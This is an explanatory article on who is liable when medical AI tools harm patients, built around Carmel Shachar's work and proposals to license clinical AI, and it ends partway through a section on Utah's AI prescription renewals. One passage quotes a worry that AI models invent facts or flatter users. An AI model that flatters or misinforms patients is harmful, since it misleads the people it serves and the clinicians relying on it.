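# Carmel Shachar on liability for harms from medical AI tools

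## Shachar's question: who is responsible when a doctor follows a faulty algorithm?

Carmel Shachar is a health lawyer at Harvard Law School who has written, mostly with co-authors, about who should be responsible when an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury. American hospitals use these tools to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness and suggest treatments. Lawyers often discuss them as clinical algorithms, a broader term for any rule or model that guides care decisions, from a simple risk score to a machine-learning system. When a doctor injures a patient by acting on a wrong output, the patient may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital, the company that developed the tool, or nobody.

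Shachar was executive director of the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's research center for health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics, until 2023. She is now an assistant clinical professor at Harvard Law School and directs its Health Law and Policy Clinic, according to the school's profile *Carmel Shachar*. Most of her scholarship is about access to care, telehealth and digital health products. Her work on AI liability consists of a few short articles, a set of slides and some comments to the press.

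In April 2023, after Shachar had published an article on biased algorithms in the medical journal JAMA, the Danish site Sciencenews interviewed her. Sjøgren (2023), in *Algorithms and artificial intelligence challenge healthcare systems*, paraphrased her view that doctors have so far been responsible for decisions about patients and for mistakes in those decisions. An algorithm's recommendation makes responsibility less clear, because developers can say they only write software and do not understand medicine, while doctors can say they understand medicine but did not train as data experts. Neither wants the liability, because malpractice awards in the United States can be huge.

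Shachar wanted a regulatory system that keeps bias out of algorithms and "clarifies the responsibility for any incorrect healthcare decisions" that follow from their recommendations, but she did not say which party should pay. She also worried about algorithms that keep changing after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them, because the version in use may differ from the one the agency examined.

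Under current law, a doctor who says they were following a faulty algorithm has a weak defense in court, and the algorithm's developer has a stronger one. This is because of rules that judges made long before anyone used AI in a clinic.

### What an injured patient must prove

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen set out the liability rules in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024). Cohen has written with Shachar on other subjects, but she did not contribute to this chapter. Malpractice is a negligence claim against a clinician. The patient must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the doctor owed a duty, the doctor breached it, the breach caused the injury, and damage resulted.

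A doctor's duty is to meet the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would give in the same circumstances. Courts determine this standard by hearing expert witnesses on what competent doctors do, so professional custom matters more than whether the treatment turned out well. Where the profession is divided, a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" will typically avoid liability too, even if that practice is outdated.

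A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and sometimes for the negligence of independent doctors it presented to patients as its own. It is also liable for its own failures, such as admitting a doctor to its staff without checking the doctor's record.

Product liability is the claim against a product's maker or seller. American courts developed its strict form in the 1960s because injured consumers had trouble proving that manufacturers were careless. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even if it took all possible care. The defect may be a flaw in the design, an error in manufacturing a particular item, or inadequate instructions or warnings. The doctrine applies to products, and most courts that had considered healthcare software by 2024 were reluctant to apply it because they saw a program that only advises a doctor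 as closer to a service.

### A doubled dose

Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends 10 milligrams a day of a blood thinner for a patient who would usually get 5. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

The patient can easily show duty and damage. To prove breach, the patient's expert will testify that a competent doctor would have prescribed 5 milligrams. The software's recommendation of 10 is no defense in itself. Price, Gerke and Cohen read current law to mean that a doctor who departs from the standard of care and injures a patient is probably liable whatever the AI advised. The doctor's best reply is that competent colleagues already follow this tool, so following it has become one accepted way to practice. FDA clearance or a professional guideline would support that argument, but so far it would succeed for few tools. Causation may be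 harder for the patient to prove. People on ordinary doses of blood thinners also bleed, so the patient must show that the extra 5 milligrams probably caused the bleeding.

If the hospital employs the doctor, the doctor's negligence on the job is enough to make the hospital liable. If the doctor is an independent contractor, as many hospital doctors are, the patient must show that the hospital presented the doctor as its agent and, in many courts, that the patient relied on this. The patient can instead argue that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps because it bought the software without asking how it had been validated, or kept using it after earlier overdoses. Price, Gerke and Cohen think courts could adapt the duty to vet medical staff to cover these cases. They concede that judges may be reluctant to treat software like a new hire, and that hospitals don't yet have much common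 practice that courts could use to decide whether a purchase was careless. They doubt that courts will require a hospital to supervise every recommendation in real time.

The developer is the hardest party for the patient to hold liable. The patient could allege negligence, for example because the company never tested the software on people with weak kidneys. The patient could also argue that the dosing formula was a design defect and that the missing caution about kidney disease was a failure to warn. But Mello and Guha (2024) found in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that courts expect the patient to explain how and why the error arose, not just show that the software produced a bad number. Most states also require proof that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. A patient who cannot examine how the model works will struggle to prove any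 of this.

Federal law can sometimes bar the claim through preemption, the doctrine by which it displaces conflicting state law. Injury claims are mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that preemption bars claims challenging the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA cleared only as equivalent to one already on sale. Almost all AI devices had come through that easier route by 2024, and Price, Gerke and Cohen counted only three with premarket approval. Some advisory software does not count as a medical device, so this protection does not cover it. Most developers are instead protected by the difficulty of proving a defect and by doubt over whether software is a product.

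In another version of the case, the patient does need 10 milligrams and the software correctly recommends it, but the doctor distrusts the advice and prescribes the usual 5. The patient has a stroke that the higher dose would have prevented. Under current doctrine the doctor is most likely not liable, because 5 milligrams was the standard of care. Without the doctor's liability, the hospital has none as the employer. The developer's software was right, so probably nobody owes the patient compensation.

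The two versions together give doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Price, Gerke and Cohen regard this as a loss, since much of the promise of these tools lies in advice that improves on current practice. They expect this to change as following AI becomes part of the standard of care in one specialty after another. The change would first protect doctors who accept unusual advice and only later, if at all, expose those who reject it to liability.

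### Software injuries in court

In a review from early 2024, Mello and Guha searched 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside medicine. Very little of what they found concerned modern AI. Judges did not distinguish AI from ordinary software, so courts may apply a ruling about an old scheduling program to a neural network.

Some of the medical cases concerned software for managing care. In *Lowe v. Cerner* the court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Others involved software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* a human error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine, and the suit named the physicians, a technician and the clinic. Plaintiffs who sued device developers often failed because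 they pointed to the malfunction but could not identify a design flaw.

The case closest to the doubled dose is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program classified Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, as "normal", and he died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the claim that the physicians should have scrutinized the result or reached the right answer themselves could go to trial. The negligence claim against the developer failed. The developer's license agreement left final decisions to the physicians, and the company was not a "healthcare provider" under Alabama law.

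*Sampson* is one state's decision, and courts elsewhere have let negligence claims against software developers go forward. But it bears directly on the excuses Shachar described. The developer's argument that it only supplies software succeeded, partly because of a contract to which the patient was not a party. Hospitals can negotiate such contracts, and Mello and Guha advise them to make developers pay for errors in a model's output, while the hospital pays for errors in how it deploys the model. This divides the cost between developer and hospital but does little for a patient who cannot prove a claim against either.

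Whether software is a product remains in dispute. Nicolas Terry, a health law professor, says in the Petrie-Flom Center's podcast *Malfunction, Malpractice?* that, apart from a few old cases, it is. A later ruling, *Garcia*, supports him. A mother sued over her son's death after he had used the Character.AI chatbot, and the defendants argued that the chatbot was a service. A federal court held that it was a product because the mother attributed the harm to defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026). But *Garcia* concerned a consumer chatbot that people used without a doctor's involvement, and courts had relied on the doctor's role when they called clinical software a service. The reasoning in *Garcia* may therefore carry over more readily to an autonomous diagnostic tool than to software that advises doctors on dosing. For AI health tools generally, *AI Enters the Exam Room*,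 by defense lawyers at Reed Smith, still calls the existence of a "product" the threshold issue.

### Mock jurors and the doctor who overrules the tool

Few of these disputes have reached a jury, so researchers have turned to simulated ones. In November 2026 Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for Axios on an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had published in the journal NEJM AI the year before. More than 1,300 laypeople read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five versions. The control version left AI out. In the others an AI tool had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the tool was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates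 legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim between them give these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | about 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the tumor. Information about error rates also made them more lenient toward the radiologist who had disagreed with the tool. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

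The radiologist was wrong in every version of the experiment, so the results measure the penalty for overruling a tool that turned out to be correct, not for disagreeing with AI in general. In a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75 percent found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after receiving the AI's warning, had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

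A scan has no equivalent of the "usual dose" that protects a cautious prescriber. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the blood-thinner example. In that study, 1,202 American adults considered the case of a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. Doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of a standard dose scored 5.45, and those who rejected it for a nonstandard one scored 4.74. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting scored 5.16 and rejecting 5.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

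Laypeople judged the doctor who follows unusual advice about as reasonable as the doctor who refuses it, whereas legal doctrine would probably hold the first liable and excuse the second. This is some comfort to the doctor who doubled the dose, but only limited evidence of how a real case would end. The participants were responding individually to a written story. In a real case, experts would testify about the standard of care, and most suits settle or end before a jury hears them.

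Doctors are seeking legal protection before the case law develops. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The association wants claims to be brought instead against developers and vendors, and against hospitals or insurers that require a particular tool. In a case like *Sampson*, that would make the developer a defendant again and could remove the physicians.

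## The federal rule on biased algorithms and Shachar's proposed safe harbor

Nearly four years before the American Medical Association asked for that protection, Shachar and Gerke (2023) proposed a narrower one in *Prevention of Bias and Discrimination in Clinical Practice Algorithms*. It would protect clinicians from claims that they had discriminated against a patient by relying on a biased algorithm. Shachar and Sara Gerke, who was then at Penn State Dickinson Law, were responding to a rule the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had proposed under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal funds.

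### Who must comply

The protected grounds are race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. Those bound by the rule include hospitals, clinics, physicians' practices, nursing homes, health insurers and state Medicaid agencies, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Few American providers fall outside the law, because Medicare and Medicaid payments count as federal funds. The law generally doesn't cover a company that only sells software to hospitals.

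HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) can investigate a provider and suspend or end its federal funding. Patients can also sue for compensatory damages. In *Legal tools to address discrimination by algorithm*, slides for a 2022 talk in Copenhagen, Shachar pointed out that patients have no such right under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

HHS published the proposed rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, on August 4, 2022. Section 92.210 would have prohibited providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms used in their decisions. HHS explained that a provider would not be liable for an algorithm it did not develop, but might be liable for a decision it made by relying on a biased one. This distinction does little to help a hospital that buys its software, because the hospital buys it to rely on it.

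The Section 1557 rule is part of discrimination law, not tort law. A doctor accused of malpractice can point to what competent colleagues do, but a provider that treated a patient worse on a protected ground is not excused because every other hospital uses the same biased tool. OCR can also act before anyone has proved an injury. Still, a single misdiagnosis can lead to both kinds of claim, and both raise the question of who should pay for a fault in the software. Section 1557 largely places that burden on the user, because it seldom applies to developers.

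### Why Shachar and Gerke objected

Shachar and Gerke accepted that biased algorithms are a real problem, some because they are biased by design and others because they were trained on biased data. Their examples were a tool for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that misdiagnosed people with certain accents, a program for telling malignant moles from benign ones that was trained mostly on data from light-skinned patients, and a scheduling tool that encouraged clinics to double-book lower-income patients because they were more likely to miss appointments.

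They objected to the choice of who must find the bias. According to Shachar's slides, the sources of bias in machine-learning tools are often very difficult, "if not impossible", to identify. HHS had written its proposal mainly for simpler algorithms and, for more complex ones, urged physicians to consult the American Medical Association's framework for trustworthy AI. But a doctor who may be liable for relying on a biased tool needs to know whether it is biased, and that takes training in data and computer science.

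According to the summary in TechTarget's *More Guidance Needed to Curb Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm Use*, Shachar and Gerke thought this was beyond most clinicians outside the largest health systems. A small practice would have to accept more liability or do without the tools. They expected innovation to slow and patients of smaller providers to miss out on any benefits of the tools, so a rule meant to reduce inequity could add to it.

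They suggested that HHS could create a safe harbor, a rule that would protect clinicians from liability under § 92.210 if they proved that they had followed a recognized set of policies, such as the American Medical Association's framework. They also said that HHS should work with the FDA on standards for assessing whether an algorithm is biased, and that the FDA should tell developers what it expects them to do about bias before they submit a device for review.

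### A missed melanoma

Suppose a small dermatology practice that bills Medicare buys the mole classifier. A patient with dark skin has a suspicious mole, the program labels it benign, and the doctor sends the patient home. A year later another doctor diagnoses melanoma.

Under the 2022 proposal, the patient could argue that the practice discriminated by race when it relied on a tool that works worse on dark skin. The practice could not defend itself by saying that another company had built the tool. The practice might owe damages, and OCR might investigate it. The developer would probably owe nothing under Section 1557.

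With the safe harbor, the practice could defeat the claim under § 92.210 by producing records that showed it had followed the framework in choosing and using the classifier. Section 1557 would still not cover the developer, so nobody would compensate the patient for the discrimination. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, because the safe harbor would not cover tort claims, or try to prove that the developer sold a defective product. Both claims would be as hard to win as they are for any other patient.

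The safe harbor's effect would depend on whom it covered. TechTarget describes it as protection for health care professionals, while Shachar's slides refer to health care providers, a term that can include hospitals. A patient whose doctor worked for a hospital could still bring a discrimination claim against the hospital if the safe harbor covered only individuals, but not if it covered hospitals too. Hospitals are better placed than individual doctors to test software and to bargain with its developer.

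The proposal depends on the FDA standards, because a safe harbor without them would relieve the user of liability and put no new pressure on the developer. A developer required to show how its classifier performs on dark skin might have fixed the problem or warned buyers about it. Shachar and Gerke wanted to keep the burden from falling disproportionately on clinicians, not to remove it altogether. On the slides, Shachar urged providers to make sure that the responsibility "does not fall just on them".

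### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that bias is hard for users to detect. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (2026), examined 198,823 emergency admissions to a large Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. They sorted the patients into 270 groups by sex, race, age and language, and calculated how many patients a group would need for a disparity to be reliably detectable. Detecting a large gap, such as an outcome that affects 20 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, requires a group of at least 175 patients. Every group defined by a single trait was big enough, but only about 65 percent of the groups defined by all four traits were. For a gap between 40 and 50 percent, the share fell to 20 percent. A dermatology practice with a few thousand patients would have far less data.

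Checking tools for discrimination also seems to take a long time. OCR estimated that an organization could review all its decision tools in one hour. La Cava and colleagues think this is probably too low by orders of magnitude, since one review of a two-variable formula for kidney function took ten months.

There is much less evidence that liability keeps providers from adopting AI. On the slides, Shachar predicted that rigorous enforcement against machine-learning tools "will likely" hinder their use. Another JAMA Viewpoint, described in HealthITAnalytics' *More Legal Clarification Needed For Clinical Algorithm Development, Use*, warned that directives from HHS and the FDA might stifle research and worsen patient outcomes, but this too was an argument about what might happen. A convincing test would compare adoption by similar providers before and after the rule, or under stricter and looser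 liability. Deterrence is plausible because compliance is difficult and costly, but that doesn't show how large the effect is.

Deterrence can also protect patients, as when a practice with many dark-skinned patients decides against the mole classifier because it works poorly for them. The equity argument is strongest for tools that would help small providers' patients despite some bias. It is weakest for tools biased against those patients, but a safe harbor would encourage the use of both kinds.

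La Cava and colleagues have a different concern, that the final rule HHS issued in 2024 could lead providers to choose less accurate or less fair tools. The rule requires providers to examine tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, so providers may prefer tools that leave these traits out. A developer who had added race to correct a known disparity would then lose customers for it.

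#### Would users stop checking?

A safe harbor could weaken the reason to look for bias. Once a practice has completed the required steps, it gains no further legal protection by investigating a doctor's suspicion that the classifier does badly on dark skin. The seriousness of this problem depends on what the steps are. If the framework required the practice to ask the developer for results by skin tone and to act on reports of errors, many practices would check more than they do now. If it required only a written policy and a training session, a practice could be protected without checking the classifier at all. A professional association's general principles are closer to this weaker version unless someone turns them into specific tests.

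Those who favor keeping responsibility with users can argue that a hospital liable for bias has a reason to demand test results before it signs a contract. A large hospital chain has more bargaining power than a three-doctor practice, so this argument supports a safe harbor limited to small providers more than one for everybody. Omar, a lawyer writing in the *Denver Law Review*, concedes that developers may be unwilling to test for bias, disclose it or fix it, which leaves hospitals in a difficult position. But he argues that hospitals can improve accountability considerably by applying familiar principles of data governance to the algorithms they adopt. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the National Health Law Program, a patient advocacy group, welcomed the prohibition on users and called for strong enforcement.

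There is also a mathematical reason to judge providers by the steps they took. Suppose that in each of two groups, a screening tool catches 80 percent of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who do not. The disease affects 20 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Of every 100 people in the first group, the tool correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 16, so half of those flagged are ill. In the second group, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 10, so 80 percent of those flagged are ill. The developer can set different thresholds to make a warning equally reliable in both groups, but then the error rates will differ.

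La Cava and colleagues explain that more data or separate models for each group cannot remove this conflict. Someone can call either difference unfair, so a developer may fear that every design breaks the rule. They want HHS to say which errors count as discrimination, and they suggest a standard implementation guide that would offer instructions and legal protection and demand less of providers with few resources. Their proposal is close to Shachar and Gerke's, but focuses more on what the steps should be. La Cava and colleagues add that OCR might announce a safe harbor itself, but that courts may now give less weight to an agency's reading of the law.

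These points don't answer the objection about the injured patient, because a safe harbor takes away the patient's claim and offers nothing in its place. The FDA standards might prevent some injuries, but they would not compensate patients for those that still occur.

### The final rule of 2024

HHS published the final rule on May 6, 2024. Mello (2024), in *Antidiscrimination Law Meets Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it makes users of AI legally responsible for managing the risk of discrimination, and thought this raised questions of fairness. HHS had kept the allocation of responsibility that Shachar and Gerke objected to.

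The current text is in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online edition of the regulations. HHS replaced "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything from a paper flowchart to a neural network if a provider uses it to support clinical decisions. Providers now have three obligations:

- They must not discriminate through the use of these tools.
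- They must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify uses of tools that take race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from OCR dated January 10, explains what counts as "reasonable efforts." A provider might read the research literature, ask vendors which variables a tool uses, keep a register of its tools, train staff to override doubtful results, or audit how a tool performs in practice. In judging these efforts, OCR may consider the provider's size and resources, what information was available at the time, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.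 OCR would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice.

One of OCR's examples is an older formula for kidney function that adjusts results for Black patients and has led to fewer of them getting specialist referrals and places on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to a newer formula without the race adjustment, or keep the old one and make sure that staff do not refer Black patients less often.

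The rule gives Shachar and Gerke part of what they wanted. The allowance for size addresses some of their concern about small providers, and the list of measures is more concrete than a reference to the American Medical Association's framework. But it is not a safe harbor, because OCR decides case by case, after the event, and a practice cannot know in advance that it has done enough. Reasonable efforts also satisfy only the second and third obligations, so as the rule is worded, a provider that made every reasonable effort could still violate the first.

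The mole classifier shows another gap. It uses a photograph as input and not the patient's race, so the duties to identify and reduce risk probably do not apply to it, although the general prohibition does. La Cava and colleagues point out more broadly that many well-known cases of bias involved tools that did not use a protected trait. One widely used program for choosing patients for extra care left race out but predicted an outcome correlated with race, which led to significant bias.

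The request for FDA standards was less successful. In its letter, HHS distinguished the agencies that regulate the tools from OCR, which regulates their use. A separate HHS rule gave users some help by requiring developers of certified health software to disclose information about their predictive tools. But in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC, the HHS office responsible for health software, proposed removing the "model card" requirement for AI, under which developers disclose such details. If that change takes effect, providers will have the same duty to look for bias but less information to use. Health organizations were still asking for help in June 2026, when Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that they wanted HHS to coordinate its AI policy across agencies and help them evaluate tools.

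### Enforcement in 2026

Section 92.210 remains in force. Its general prohibition took effect on July 5, 2024, and the duties to identify and reduce risk on May 1, 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule stands. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability.

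It is much less certain how HHS will enforce these requirements against biased software. Section 1557 uses the enforcement mechanisms of older civil rights laws, which for race means Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In July 2026 HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. OCR will now treat a statistical disparity only as possible evidence of intent. This could matter a great deal for algorithms, because bias in software is usually unintended. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, and HHS has not amended § 92.210. But OCR may well interpret the two consistently in cases about race.

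Private suits face a similar obstacle. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact. If courts apply that limit to racial claims under Section 1557, the right to sue that Shachar emphasized in 2022 will be of little use to most patients harmed by a biased tool. OCR has also focused on other issues. HHS (2026) announced in September that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 at Duke's medical school, in a case about student admissions.

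The patient with the missed melanoma would therefore have a weak discrimination claim today unless the practice had meant to treat dark-skinned patients worse. A practice that bought the classifier in good faith may already have more protection than Shachar and Gerke's safe harbor would have given it, and would not have to show that it had checked the tool for bias.

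## The proposal to license medical AI and tie liability to its autonomy

The safe harbor would have protected clinicians from a discrimination claim without making anyone else liable. A later proposal that Shachar co-wrote does assign liability. In November 2025, Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Software as a Medical Practitioner* in JAMA Internal Medicine with Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra. They argued that regulators should license clinical AI much as they license clinicians, and that liability should shift to the developer as the software comes to act on its own.

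### Why device review fits general-purpose models badly

The FDA reviews software with a medical purpose as "software as a medical device", a category modeled on its review of hardware such as pacemakers. By late 2025 it had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks such as detecting high-risk lesions in lung scans. The developer states each tool's intended use on the label, and the FDA can judge the tool's performance on a finite set of cases.

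Large language models don't suit this process. According to the summary in Dattani (2025), *From Software to Practitioner*, Bressman and his co-authors first argue that the FDA's guidance is written for a fixed algorithm and a single review, with a plan for any later changes, but a generative model's behavior can shift whenever its developer fine-tunes it or revises its policies. Shachar raised the same worry about changing algorithms in 2023. Labeling is also difficult because one model might interpret a scan, dose a drug and counsel a patient, and nobody can list every use beforehand.

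Device review also assumes that one manufacturer controls the product. A hospital's AI assistant may combine one company's base model, a second company's fine-tuning and a third company's plug-in. This also matters for liability, because an injured patient would have to work out which company caused the error.

The FDA never reviews most of these products. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision without making it, and companies classify nearly all AI platforms that way, according to Medscape's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). Bressman (2026) noted in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the agency had not authorized any generative model as of April 2026. Licensing generative AI would therefore mostly fill a gap in oversight.

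### How a model would get and keep a license

The precedent is the physician assistant or nurse practitioner, who treats patients under a doctor's supervision or in collaboration with one. Penn LDI, the health economics institute where Bressman is a senior fellow, compares the licensing of clinicians with the proposed process for AI, which would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer applies for a license for the base model and defines the competences it needs. The model takes a test for each, as medical graduates take national board examinations.
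2. The model works under supervision in an accredited "implementation center", a health system with expertise in AI. This is its equivalent of a residency.
3. The license sets a scope of practice. It specifies which functions the model may perform, for which patients, with how much autonomy and under what supervision.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions the model may perform there. The committee monitors the results and can withdraw permission or turn the model off.
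5. The model retakes updated tests every year, and a board reviews reports of its clinical performance.
6. The board also handles complaints. It can put a model on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the license, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Bressman and his co-authors would prefer a new federal digital licensing board to license medical AI. Alternatively, existing bodies could share the work, with the FDA assessing models before release and state medical boards handling oversight and discipline. A single federal assessment would spare developers from applying to 50 states.

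Repeated testing suits changing software better than a single review does. But a yearly test would still leave a frequently updated model running for months in versions that nobody had examined, unless major updates triggered a new test. Disciplining a model is also harder than disciplining a doctor, because if a board suspended a widely used model, hundreds of hospitals might lose it at once. A board could therefore be slow to act even on a serious fault.

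### Who would be liable

According to Penn LDI, the rule would make the supervising clinician and the institution liable when the model has a restricted license or performs a higher-risk function. Developers would become liable as the model gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. Dattani adds that developers' responsibility would extend to malpractice, and that a clear division of liability would allow an AI insurance market to develop.

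The first half of the rule is close to current law, under which doctors and hospitals are liable for most decisions they make with software. The second half would be a large change. In *Sampson*, the Alabama heart-screening case, the negligence claim against the developer failed partly because the company was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. A company would find it harder to make that argument if its product held a license to practice. A malpractice standard would also help the patient, because an expert could compare the software's decision with what a competent clinician would have done, without anyone having to explain how the model reached it.

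#### The blood thinner with a doctor, and without one

In the earlier example, a doctor approves the software's doubled dose of a blood thinner and the patient bleeds. A doctor who approves each dose is supervising the software, so the doctor and the hospital would be liable, as they probably are today. Doctors would therefore still have a reason to follow AI only when it agrees with them. The license might still affect the evidence. If its terms required supervisors to check kidney function before approving a higher dose, the patient's expert could cite them against a doctor who skipped the check, and a doctor who did the check could cite them in defense.

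Suppose the patient has taken 5 milligrams a day for a year and the software renews the prescription without a doctor. The patient has recently developed a stomach ulcer, but the software doesn't ask about it, and the patient has a serious bleed. If the license treats renewals as a lower-risk function that the software may perform alone, the developer is liable. The rule would make a difference in this case because, under current law, the patient might have no clinician to sue over the renewal and would face the usual difficulties in suing the developer.

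The result depends on classifying the renewal as lower-risk, which is open to dispute. Renewing a prescription is routine, but a patient on blood thinners can die from a bleed. If the renewal counts as higher-risk, the rule would hold a supervising clinician liable, and here there isn't one. The rule therefore makes clear who is liable only if software never performs a higher-risk function alone.

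Whoever classifies the risk also decides who pays. The licensing board would be the natural choice because it sets the scope of practice, but each hospital could narrow that scope. A hospital that required a doctor to approve every renewal would take on liability that the developer would otherwise bear, so it would have a financial reason to let the software work alone. Developers would have the opposite incentive, and could apply only for restricted licenses, leaving doctors to sign off on hundreds of renewals a day with little time to look at any of them.

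If several developers worked on a tool, someone would also have to divide the liability among them. The core license covers the base model, but a second company's fine-tuning might have removed the question about ulcers. Making the license holder pay would be simple for the patient but harsh on a company that had no part in the change. If only the company at fault had to pay, the patient would have to find out which one that was. A legislature could let the patient collect from any of them and let the companies divide the cost by contract.

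"Liable" could also mean either that the developer pays whenever a renewal causes a bleed or that it pays only when a competent clinician would have refused the renewal. Dattani's mention of malpractice suggests the narrower meaning, since malpractice requires negligence. The choice matters most to patients who had no ulcer and bled anyway, because they would receive nothing under a negligence standard. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate patients even for bleeds that no doctor could have prevented, so it would probably charge more for the software or exclude blood thinners.

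### What kind of test, and for whom

Bressman told Medscape that the framework is an alternative to the FDA's current pathways, not a step-by-step guide, and that many details remain to be worked out. He thought oversight after release was perhaps the most important part, and did not think it was the FDA's strength. Eve Rittenberg, a primary care physician who wrote the accompanying JAMA Internal Medicine editorial with Perlis and Inouye, welcomed the proposal as a new way to make AI in medicine safe and effective.

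Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, had more doubts. A model can give humanlike answers without reasoning like a person, so he thinks regulators need tests designed for AI rather than adapted board exams. A model may also do very well on one test and fail badly on another. When a person passes an exam, the score is some evidence that they can do related tasks the exam left out. If that isn't true of AI, a license based on a sample of tasks is much weaker evidence of competence. McCoy expects safeguards to develop piecemeal instead, some through malpractice suits.

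Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel put more weight on exams in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which JAMA published in April 2026. Their proposal is mainly for agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that a model would have to match or beat the median recent human score on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in a particular clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. The license would cover a defined scope in that setting and expire after a year or two unless renewed.

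Earlier that month, Bressman had written that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark." He worried that models can excel at exam questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably in real settings. He is right that the exam requirement would exclude few current models, so most of the screening would have to happen during the supervised period in Bergman's plan.

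The two proposals also differ in whom they make responsible. Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within HHS, funded by developers' fees, but Bergman said that the institution using the AI "carries real responsibility." He meant that hospitals should test a model on their own patients, monitor it and report harm. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital. He did not say who should pay damages. But a clinic that neglected these duties could face its own negligence claim, even over a fully autonomous model, whereas the 2025 rule would hold the developer responsible.

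That could be hard on the clinics Bergman most wants to help. He described a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians, where a licensed model takes histories and handles routine cases. Such a center would have few staff to validate a model and little money to defend a lawsuit. Making the developer liable would suit the center better, provided the developer could pay.

### Utah's prescription renewals

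Utah has allowed something like the blood-thinner example since around the start of 2026. The state waived some of its rules for a year so that an AI chatbot from the startup Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about medical history. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service.

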